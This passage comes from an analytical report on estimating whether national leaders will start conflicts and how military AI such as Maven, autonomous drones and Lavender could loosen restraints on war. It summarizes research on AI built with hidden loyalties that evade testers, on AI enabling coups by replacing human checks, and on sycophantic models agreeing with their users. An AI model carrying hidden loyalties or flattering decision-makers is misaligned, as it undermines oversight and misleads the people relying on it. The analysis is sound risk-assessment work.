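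Both findings could accurately describe their data. Bertoli and colleagues suggest that voters who expect trouble may prefer an older leader. Suppose 100 countries face a dangerous period and another 100 face a quiet one. A younger leader has a 10 percent chance of starting a dispute in a dangerous period and a 2 percent chance in a quiet one. An older leader lowers either risk by a quarter. Voters choose an older leader in 80 of the dangerous cases and 30 of the quiet ones.

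| | Older leaders | Younger leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous period | 80 leaders at 7.5 percent | 20 leaders at 10 percent |
| Quiet period | 30 leaders at 1.5 percent | 70 leaders at 2 percent |
| Average chance of starting a dispute | 5.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

Older leaders would appear about one and a half times as dangerous as younger ones, even though choosing an older leader always made the country safer. Comparing close elections removes this distortion because voters were evenly split between the candidates.

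The reversal in personalist regimes fits this explanation, since no wary public chooses those rulers. But it could also occur because dictators who take large risks seldom live to be old. Wary voters also can't fully explain the effect of age, because Horowitz and colleagues found that it was largest in intermediate regimes, where voters presumably have less say than in full democracies.

This may be partly because the two studies compare different things. Older and younger candidates differ in experience, generation and often party, as well as in age. If younger candidates more often came from challenger parties, some of their apparent aggression could be due to the change of party. The 2005 data also include leaders who grew old in office, and some of the difference in those data may come from their long tenure or the states they governed.

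An assessor should not raise the risk estimate because a leader is old. For elected leaders, the close-election result is better evidence than the 2005 study and suggests that older age goes with less risk. For personalist rulers, even the 2005 study links age with less risk. This evidence also weakens the risk index in *Why Leaders Fight*. According to Serwer, the book counts older age among the traits that make leaders more likely to start wars, especially in democracies. That may be one reason Reagan, who took office at 69, scored so high.

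### Many traits and few conflicts

Researchers have tested dozens of traits on much the same data. If 30 traits had no effect and a researcher tested each at the usual 5 percent threshold, one or two would look significant on average. The chance of at least one such false result would be 79 percent (1 − 0.95³⁰), assuming the traits were independent. Berry and Fowler raise this worry about studies of leaders' characteristics in general. Two studies that use LEAD also don't confirm each other as two separate samples would, because they contain the same leaders, wars and coding errors.

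Conflict is also rare enough that chance alone can produce large differences between groups of leaders. If leaders with a certain trait account for 500 of 10,000 leader-years, and the trait makes no difference, we would expect them to start about 20 disputes at the average rate of 4 percent a year. The number could easily be anywhere from 11 to 29, which would put their observed rate between 2.2 and 5.8 percent. For wars, at 0.2 percent a year, we would expect only one. The true uncertainty is even larger because years under the same leader are not independent of each other.

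A profile should also predict conflicts that its creators had not seen, but few researchers have tested this properly. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis held back half of their leader-years for a test, but they chose them at random, so the data on Khrushchev for 1958 could be in one half and the data for 1959 in the other. The model could then do well partly because it had been fitted to the same leaders and periods. A harder test would be to fit the model to the years before 1980, for example, and use it to predict later disputes.

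Most of the leader data end in 2004, so even that test would not show how well a profile works now. Researchers could measure that by publishing scores for every current leader and later checking them against new disputes. If 4 percent of leader-years include a new dispute, 190 leaders would have about 38 such leader-years over five years, enough for a rough test.

### What leader traits add to a forecast

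Forecasters can already predict a good deal from structural data such as a country's borders, wealth, power and recent conflicts. Adding the leader's biography to such data improved the *Why Leaders Fight* models only slightly.

*Leaders Matter* (Rodeck, 2025), an analysis on a personal blog, found that adding leader traits to a model barely improved its predictions of whether a country had an armed conflict in a given year. The analysis used about 7,900 observations from 1946 to 2010. Leader traits slightly raised the model's precision, the share of predicted conflicts that occurred, but not its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of actual conflicts the model predicted. Rodeck still concludes that leader traits improve prediction, which these results hardly support.

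The analysis is only modest evidence about attacks on other states, because it includes civil wars and predicts ongoing conflicts rather than new ones. A country at war last year is quite likely to be at war this year whoever leads it, so the leader's traits can add little to the prediction.

In the same data, leaders one standard deviation more willing to use force had 23 percent higher odds of conflict. A trait can therefore be noticeably associated with conflict and still hardly improve a forecast. One reason is that structural data already reflect some of the leader's influence. If a ruler has started three disputes in five years, a model that counts recent disputes captures his aggression even if it includes no data about him personally. Biography and personality should therefore improve forecasts most for a new leader, whose decisions have not yet affected the state's record.

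### False alarms

In any given year, even a fairly good profile will mostly flag leaders who don't start a conflict. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 leaders, or 4 percent, will start one, and that a profile flags half of those 40 and a fifth of the other 960. It flags 20 leaders who will start a conflict and 192 who won't, so only about 9 percent of the flagged leaders will start one.

The flag is still informative, since flagged leaders have a 9.4 percent chance of starting a conflict within a year, compared with 2.5 percent for the rest. But leaders the profile does not flag start half of the conflicts. Among 190 current national leaders, it would flag about 40. About four of those would start a conflict within the year, and so would about four of the remaining 150 or so.

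The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table shows the result for the same profile at the rough yearly rate for starting a war, at the 4 percent used in the example, and at the higher dispute rate that Horowitz and Stam found.

| Share of all leaders who start one in a year | Correct alarms per 1,000 leaders | False alarms per 1,000 leaders | Chance for a flagged leader | Chance for an unflagged leader |
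|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent (war) | 1 | 200 | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 4 percent (dispute) | 20 | 192 | 9.4 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 12 percent (dispute, higher estimate) | 60 | 176 | 25 percent | 8 percent |

This imaginary profile is probably better than any real one, because the odds that a leader it flags starts a conflict are four times those of a leader it doesn't flag, while the traits with the best evidence behind them have odds ratios of about 2 or less. A profile with an odds ratio of 2 that also flagged a fifth of the peaceful leaders would flag only a third of the leaders who start a conflict, and about 6.5 percent of the leaders it flagged would start one.

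At a 4 percent base rate, a profile that catches half of the leaders who start conflicts could flag only about 2 percent of the others, instead of 20 percent, if half of its alarms are to be correct. No profile in the research on leaders comes close to that accuracy.

A flagged leader who has no conflict in one year may still have one later, which matters because many decisions about military technology last longer than a year. If a flagged leader's annual risk stays at 9.4 percent and the years are independent, the chance of at least one conflict over five years is about 39 percent, compared with 12 percent for an unflagged leader. The real figure for flagged leaders is probably lower, since conflicts cluster in a minority of them. Even so, a supplier considering a five-year contract has more reason to take the flag seriously than a diplomat who wants to know whether an attack is coming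 this year.

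## Finding out what military AI the leader commands and has used

Research on leaders estimates how likely a leader is to start a conflict. An assessor also needs the chance that AI would do a substantial part of the military work if he did. That chance depends mainly on what his armed forces own and can operate, and little on his character. Multiplying the two chances gives the risk of AI-enabled aggression or coercion, as in these invented figures.

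| Leader | Yearly chance of starting a conflict | Chance that AI does a substantial part | Yearly chance of AI-enabled aggression or coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, with little usable AI | 8 percent | 10 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Cautious, with the best AI | 3 percent | 90 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Aggressive, after buying good AI | 8 percent | 70 percent | 5.6 percent |

The cautious leader is more than three times as likely as the aggressive one to use AI against another state, because almost everything his army does involves AI. But the aggressive leader would become seven times as likely to do so if he bought good AI, so an assessor should find out whether he has it now and how quickly he could get it. With the cautious leader, the bigger worry may be his successor, who would inherit the arsenal.

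This calculation assumes a fixed chance of conflict. But good AI may also make a leader more willing to fight, and an assessor has to judge that effect separately.

### Where governments get military AI

Most AI expertise is in private companies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes these companies as ahead of governments at every stage, from designing chips to training the largest models. Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models but have since lifted the bans. Governments still have their own laboratories, but rich ones usually contract out much of the work. The United States did this with Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to recognize objects in surveillance data. Google was the first partner, and the data-analysis company Palantir later took over.

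Smaller states can rarely afford to train a leading model. They can license one from a foreign company, buy finished weapons from an ally, or download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Downloadable models are useful to large states too. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Once a government has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them, whereas a supplier can cancel a licence or stop sending spare parts.

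*How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict* (Dodwell, 2026) cites a warning in the 2026 Global Peace Index that AI is concentrating computing power and capital in a handful of firms and states. That is true of the largest models, but a lot of military AI costs much less. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* divides autonomous weapons into minimum viable products, military off-the-shelf systems and boutique systems, which differ greatly in sophistication and in what they require of the user. A government that could never build a boutique system may still be able to assemble a crude weapon from commercial parts.

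### The main military powers in late 2026

The United States probably has the most capable military AI in service. Steckler (2026) explains in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that its Maven system relied on image recognition for most of its history but now also uses large language models. According to one official, image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force.

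Steckler, a former army aviation officer, doubts that such a force will arrive soon. Most of the military's AI still does narrow jobs for human staff, and procurement rules, habit and a weakened industrial base hold back other uses. The army, for example, took twelve years to replace its fitness test. Autonomous drones are harder still, because the best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Building such drones in huge numbers would also require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't exist yet.

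China has an advantage in manufacturing. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" also ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and its laws require companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request. According to Mishra and colleagues, in 2020 AI adoption became an official part of Xi Jinping's plan to modernize the armed forces by 2035. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can't tell how well any of this would work in combat.

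Russia has weaker AI research but has fought far more in recent years. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year, most of which are still only as effective as their human pilots. Israel has a strong military technology sector and has used AI on a large scale to find targets.

Among smaller states, Ukraine stands out for combining foreign software with its own weapons. When it retook Kherson in 2022, it used Palantir's tools to merge commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. Many other governments have bought armed drones, but these may contain very little AI, so buying them is weak evidence that a leader commands military AI.

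A leader may also own a system that the armed forces can't use well. Steckler draws on work by Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding, who argue that military advantage depends more on reorganizing the armed forces around a technology and spreading it widely than on inventing it. This could handicap personalist rulers, since officers chosen for loyalty are probably slower to master complicated new equipment.

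### Regime type and the spread of armed drones

There seems to be no published test of whether dictatorships or democracies adopt military AI sooner. The best-studied comparable technology is the armed drone, which, like military AI, is fairly new, useful for attacks and available from foreign suppliers.

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) analysed the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. They found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and technically advanced countries were more likely to get the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones.

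Democracies and autocracies may have different reasons for wanting drones. Sauer and Schornig argue in *Killer drones* that unmanned weapons appeal to democracies because of the same interests and norms, such as reluctance to lose soldiers, that are supposed to make democracies peaceful. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) suggest in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* that autocrats may like drones because a few loyalists can supervise them centrally.

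A later study, *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. It found that regime type made no significant difference up to 2010, but that from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China, which had begun exporting them.

The same three researchers give the counts in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. The full article, which Majalla reprinted, adds that 11 of the 18 bought from China and that nine of those 11 were non-democracies. Over the same period the United States, which interpreted a 1987 agreement on missile exports strictly, sold armed drones only to France. Non-democracies were more than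 eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

A gap in access between regime types that opened because one exporter entered the market could close when another enters. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States from 2018 to 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Turkey's customers include Poland and Ukraine as well as autocracies. Use has also spread, from 16 states in 2018 to 40 in 2023, according to figures that Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite in Lawfare. If military AI spreads the same way, a government's access will depend less on its regime type than on who is selling and on what terms.

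The nearest study of AI itself, *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities* (Kouakou and Szego, 2024), measured how often AI technologies appeared in defence patents in 33 countries between 1990 and 2020. The United States was far ahead, followed by Germany and Britain. China was in the top ten, and Russia came thirtieth. Countries with stronger innovation systems integrated more AI, but the study did not test regime type. Patents also measure invention rather than use, so a state can rank low and still field AI weapons built from foreign parts.

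Two studies of trade in AI consider regime type. Yang, Yuchtman and their co-authors (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI for surveillance, especially from China and after unrest at home. Unver and Ertan looked at AI products more broadly and found that the United States and China each export to both democracies and autocracies. Neither study is about weapons, so an assessor should check what military AI a particular government has rather than infer it from the type of regime.

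### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with help from Maven, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States alone struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Steckler. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Maven was running Claude at the time and helped to generate targets and prioritize them.

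This is the clearest case so far of AI-enabled aggression, though that label doesn't settle whether the war was justified.

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 that staff could reportedly process with Claude. The main limits on the campaign were probably aircraft, munitions and the time people needed to check targets, and no longer the work of finding them. On the first day the two air forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average, although planners had presumably chosen many of the targets beforehand.

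One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, most of them children. The school had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. It had been separate for years, but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record, as Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

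Accounts differ on what part AI played. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that American officials blame the outdated data rather than the technology. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. It also quotes David Petraeus, a retired American general, who believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when that article appeared in late October.

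These accounts are compatible, since Maven could have recommended the site because its data were old, and an officer could then have approved the strike. It is harder to tell whether the pace of the campaign left anyone enough time to notice the mistake. The UN mission found that the strike was probably a war crime because, as Moffett summarizes it, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

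All of this concerns how the United States fought. There is no public evidence that an AI system recommended the war or that an AI forecast persuaded Donald Trump to order it. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If Trump expected a quick win because Maven could produce so many targets, AI influenced his decision indirectly. But Feldstein is interpreting events from outside, and nobody has published a record of what advisers told Trump about Maven before he gave the order.

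The American military also reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Steckler notes that Claude's role is still unclear, so the raid may or may not meet the definition of AI-enabled aggression.

### Autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that this drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars each.

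The drones apparently worked in two stages. An operator programmed each one to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and it stayed on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. As it approached, it selected a target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognize. Nobody could redirect or recall the drones after launch. Moffett writes that the drone that killed the three civilians strayed from its flight path and exploded near them as they ran for shelter.

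Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who want the world to condemn Russian attacks. But reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the minicomputer inside each, although the published article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. So the evidence that Russia has such drones is stronger than the evidence that this one chose its own target.

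Until then, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to keep a drone locked on a target its operator had already picked. Ukraine is now testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, and no deaths have been reported so far.

These drones can't have influenced Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, because Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and Ukraine dates the first tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026. They probably didn't widen the war either, since Russia had already been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than four years.

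The low price matters more to an assessor. A state that ranked thirtieth out of 33 for AI in defence patents fielded an autonomous weapon using a cheap American commercial computer. An assessor who looked only at the country's research laboratories or supply of advanced chips would have missed this capability.

### Israeli targeting systems in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender that reportedly produced a database of about 37,000 potential targets. Moffett cites Israeli intelligence sources who said the military tolerated significant civilian deaths in a single strike on a senior militant. A related system, Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Both systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage, according to Mishra and colleagues. The Israeli military has described Lavender as a tool for cross-checking intelligence and denied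 that it is a list of approved targets.

Whatever Lavender's exact role was, people decided how many civilian deaths to accept. A more cautious command could have used the same software with a much lower limit or required more checks before each strike. An assessor who finds that a government has such a system should therefore also find out what rules its officers follow.

The war began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and no public evidence shows that either system influenced the Israeli government's decision to respond with a full-scale war. Studies of conflict between states would also exclude a war against Hamas. The use of Lavender in Gaza therefore gives no reason to raise the estimated chance that Israel's leader will attack another state. But it is good evidence that Israeli forces can run AI targeting on a large scale, and so that AI would play a substantial part in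 any attack they made.

### Which governments appear in the record

The United States, Israel and Ukraine, three of the early heavy users of military AI, have elected governments, while Russia is an autocracy. All four have recently been at war and had access to the technology, so their records could look much the same even if regime type made no difference. These cases therefore don't show that democracies are more inclined to use AI in war.

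The record also leaves out governments that have AI but haven't been fighting. China's armed forces may well have better AI than Russia's, but they have had no recent war to use it in. Use in combat is strong evidence that a government can operate these systems. But if a country has been at peace, the fact that it hasn't used them is very weak evidence that its leader would hold back in a war.

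## Working out which restraints on war AI would loosen

Good military AI might also make a leader readier to fight by weakening some of the restraints on him. A leader who wants to attack has to accept that some of his soldiers will die, find people willing to carry out his orders, and judge whether he would win. If he only wants to threaten, he has to make the other side believe him. AI could loosen each of these restraints, though in some cases it could also tighten them.

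Nobody has measured whether leaders start more conflicts after acquiring military AI. The evidence comes from survey experiments, tests of AI models, arguments about how dictatorships work, and statistics on an older technology, so it is weaker than the evidence on regimes.

### The deaths of soldiers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of advanced AI, makes the common argument that casualties among soldiers make wars politically harder to start, and that using machines instead would lower this barrier. It adds that countries seem more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. However, most of the direct evidence is about the opinions of ordinary citizens, not the decisions of governments.

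Researchers usually study those opinions with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read versions of a story that differ in one detail. Several early experiments found that people were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that this result was exaggerated, because someone who reads that a government chose drones may infer other things about the conflict, such as that ground troops would be in unusual danger. In three new experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

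This doesn't show that voters are indifferent to casualties. In a January 2023 experiment with 1,046 American adults, the number of casualties affected support for a strike more than any other factor. McDonald and Walsh's result concerns how people react to a planned attack, before anyone has died. A government that fights with machines for two years also avoids soldiers' funerals throughout that time, and a short survey can't measure how that affects public support.

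Voters also care about the deaths of foreign civilians. Johns and Davies ran four experiments in the United States and Britain, and support for military action fell in all four when the civilian death toll was higher. The effect was moderate. AI could therefore loosen this restraint if it made strikes more precise, or tighten it if voters came to associate AI with disasters such as the strike on the school in Minab.

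Weapons that choose their own targets may be less popular than remotely piloted drones. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that people often oppose autonomous weapons in ordinary surveys, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on context. Nearly all the experiments used American respondents, and many described attacks on "terrorists", which may have inflated approval. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how voters would react to an autonomous attack on another state.

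Voters in democracies can punish a leader for casualties, but rich democracies could already attack with few losses. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. AI therefore adds little for a leader who wants to bomb a weak country. If machines became good enough, AI would make more difference to operations that still need many troops, such as taking and holding a city.

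Personalist rulers need soldiers even though they don't have to face voters. When Vladimir Putin announced the mobilization of 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left Russia. His government has since relied heavily on large payments to volunteers and on recruits from prisons. Machines that replaced soldiers would let a ruler in that position keep fighting without another mobilization. A small, rich monarchy could benefit even more, since it could field a much larger force than its population could supply.

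Using machines instead of soldiers also doesn't protect a leader's own cities if the target can hit back. An attack with few casualties is realistic only against an opponent that is too weak or too afraid to retaliate. An assessor should therefore ask which targets the leader could attack with machines alone, and whether a shortage of soldiers has restrained the leader before. If there are no such targets and no sign of such restraint, the casualty argument gives little reason to raise the estimate, whatever the type of regime.

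### People who can refuse

In both democracies and dictatorships, an order to attack passes through planners, analysts, pilots and supply officers, any of whom can object to it, delay it or leak it. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House.

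AI already reduces the number of people needed for some of this work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven system needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the war in Iraq. If each person who knows about a planned attack independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 86 percent with 2,000 people and 2 percent with 20.

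That example exaggerates the change, because a large attack still needs aircrews, mechanics and people to load the weapons. But replacing planners and analysts removes an amount of restraint disproportionate to their number, because they are among the first to learn that an attack is coming and are well placed to recognize a reckless or illegal one.

Dictators have a further reason to want fewer subordinates. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument that he and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs*. A general capable enough to win wars can also lead a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities and end up with states that work badly. AI offers dictators a way to watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

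China's Zero Trust system monitored officials by comparing more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and favouring relatives. The officials under surveillance objected, and local governments began to roll the system back in 2019. So far, governments have mostly just made announcements about replacing officials with AI. Russia's digital development minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and this year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years.

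Gunitsky and Schneier write about how dictators govern at home, but their argument extends to war. A ruler who knows he has weakened his army by promoting officers for loyalty has a reason to avoid fighting a strong neighbour. If AI gave him competent planning without ambitious generals, he would lose that reason. This effect would be largest for personalist rulers, who have the most to fear from capable officers.

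Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally, even when his orders were illegal. Someone at an AI company could give a system a hidden loyalty that testers failed to notice. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues think established democracies are at risk as well as dictatorships.

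Their argument is about taking power, and they don't claim that whoever took it would attack another country. It matters here because a successful coup of this kind would produce a personalist regime. With the cautious multiplier of 1.6, a democracy with a 4 percent yearly chance of starting a dispute would have a 6.4 percent chance after such a coup. Their argument is a forecast about more capable systems than armies have now, so it should affect a judgement about the next ten years more than a judgement about next year.

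One of the two main replies, from Gunitsky and Schneier themselves, is that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them. The ruler can't judge their work, so he ends up depending on a smaller group that he understands less well. Gunitsky suggests that in a crisis such engineers could side with a challenger and let warnings reach the ruler a few hours late. Russia's government seems to know how much it needs technical workers, since it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages when they began to leave in 2022.

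Many of these people may also be foreigners. Most autocracies can't build leading AI systems, so they have to rent them. The Emirates' largest AI data centre, for example, will be operated by the American companies OpenAI and Oracle. The American government can cut off such access. In June 2026 it issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

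In Weeks's terms, engineers who could act together against the ruler would be a new domestic audience. It is less clear that they would object to a foreign war, since they might be as enthusiastic about it as anyone else, and most of the examples concern a struggle for power at home. The reply also works only as long as AI needs people to maintain it, and foreign suppliers have no such leverage over a ruler who uses a downloaded model.

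The other reply concerns monitoring. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats. They argue that better engineering can't remove this dilemma, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when watched, and officials manipulate the figures. In China, they see the authorities repeatedly tightening control until it causes trouble and then abruptly loosening it, as they did with the "zero covid" rules in late 2022.

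The problem is the same as with profiles of leaders. Suppose 10 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting against the ruler. A system that catches 90 percent of plotters and flags only 1 percent of loyal officers would flag 9 plotters and about 100 loyal officers. If the ruler dismissed them all, he would lose about 11 loyal officers for every plotter. If he raised the threshold until the system flagged hardly any loyal officers, it would probably miss several plotters.

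Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that predicting loyalty will always involve errors, but a ruler doesn't need a perfect system. Stalin purged his officers on far worse evidence and stayed in power. Monitoring may also deter people from conspiring, even if it seldom identifies a plot. Their argument doesn't apply to replacing officers with AI, since a ruler doesn't need to predict the loyalty of officers he no longer employs.

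AI could plausibly loosen this restraint, but mostly hasn't yet. Signs to watch for in any country include a leader moving military AI under his own office, choosing its engineers for loyalty, or removing the steps at which an officer or lawyer has to approve a strike. These signs are similar to Weeks's questions about who controls the security forces, so an assessor who has already raised the estimate because of personalist rule should raise it only a little more for them.

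### Flatterers and machines

Leaders also hold back when advisers tell them that a war would go badly, but personalist rulers often lack such advisers. According to an article in Lawfare, they surround themselves with sycophants, who inflate their idea of their own abilities and make them slow to learn from mistakes. Radtke's *War is Bad Advice*, a 2014 presentation of doctoral research, used data on 2,052 defence ministers. It reported that personalist regimes were more likely to have cronies or frightened people as advisers, and that countries with such advisers were more likely to be in conflicts. The results were preliminary, and a warlike ruler may choose advisers who already agree with him.

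In principle, AI could help a ruler see how an invasion might fail, because he could ask a model privately instead of relying on advisers with careers to protect. But models trained to please their users tend to agree with them, and a dictator can choose a model, or have one adjusted, until he likes the answers. Those answers also depend on the information his staff provide about the enemy.

An experiment on older models shows why those inputs matter. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to play the leader of a nuclear-armed power and say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an attack. The five scenarios included a preemptive war, a humanitarian intervention and an invasion of a self-governing island. Chupilkin varied seven facts in each, such as whether the chance of a quick victory was at least 70 percent or at most 30 percent, and ran each of the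 640 resulting combinations 100 times.

The average score was 35. The table shows how much each fact changed it.

| Fact given to the model | Change in score |
|---|---|
| High domestic support (65 percent instead of 25) | +26 |
| High chance of quick victory | +23 |
| A closing window of opportunity | +1 |
| Many civilian deaths | −6 |
| Severe economic shock | −7 |
| Many deaths among the leader's own forces | −8 |
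| Universal international condemnation | −9 |

Popular support and likely victory together added about 48 points, while all four costs together subtracted about 29. Flatterers are also most likely to exaggerate public support and the chance of victory. A general who tells a dictator that the enemy will collapse in a week may put the same claim into the dictator's AI system, whose output then looks like independent confirmation.

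The results varied between models. Chupilkin gave four other models one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence. GPT-4o's average score was 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 39. Sonnet's score even fell by about 8 points when victory was likely. Chupilkin stresses how consistent the models were, but a government choosing between those two would have received very different advice. All of these models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what a current one would recommend. The method is still useful because a government could run the same test on any model before relying on it.

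In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested whether 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, would follow advice when identifying aircraft. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same exercise in 2022. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

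In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made no difference to the public.

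Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. Half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

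The cadets' better results may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task to begin with. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The study is a reason to doubt that soldiers will blindly obey a machine, but it can't show what a president would do with a forecast about a war, which he can't check against a picture.

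Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, are more worried about leaders. They expect governments to use AI increasingly in deciding whether to go to war, as well as in fighting. Leaders who mistake AI's fluent text for careful judgement may defer to it, and may also find it convenient to shift some of the responsibility onto a machine. This could happen in any regime. A democratic leader who wanted a war could present an AI forecast to a hesitant legislature as neutral evidence, though legislators who could examine the model's assumptions might use them to stop the leader.

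An assessor should find out whether anyone around the leader is allowed to challenge the AI's conclusions and the information behind them. AI advice probably won't restrain the leader much in a government that punishes officials for reporting bad news, but it might improve decisions where officials can argue openly. There isn't enough evidence to put a number on either effect.

### Threats that nobody can call off

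A different restraint on AI-enabled coercion is that the target may not believe the threat. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are especially hard to believe, because carrying one out would probably destroy both countries. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automation could make such threats more believable. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer will launch when its conditions are met, however disastrous the result.

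A partial precedent is Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the system as fundamentally defensive in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for policymakers. They worry more that a state could seize territory and then use an automated threat to stop anyone from helping the victim.

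Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

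| Respondents | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of the British parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

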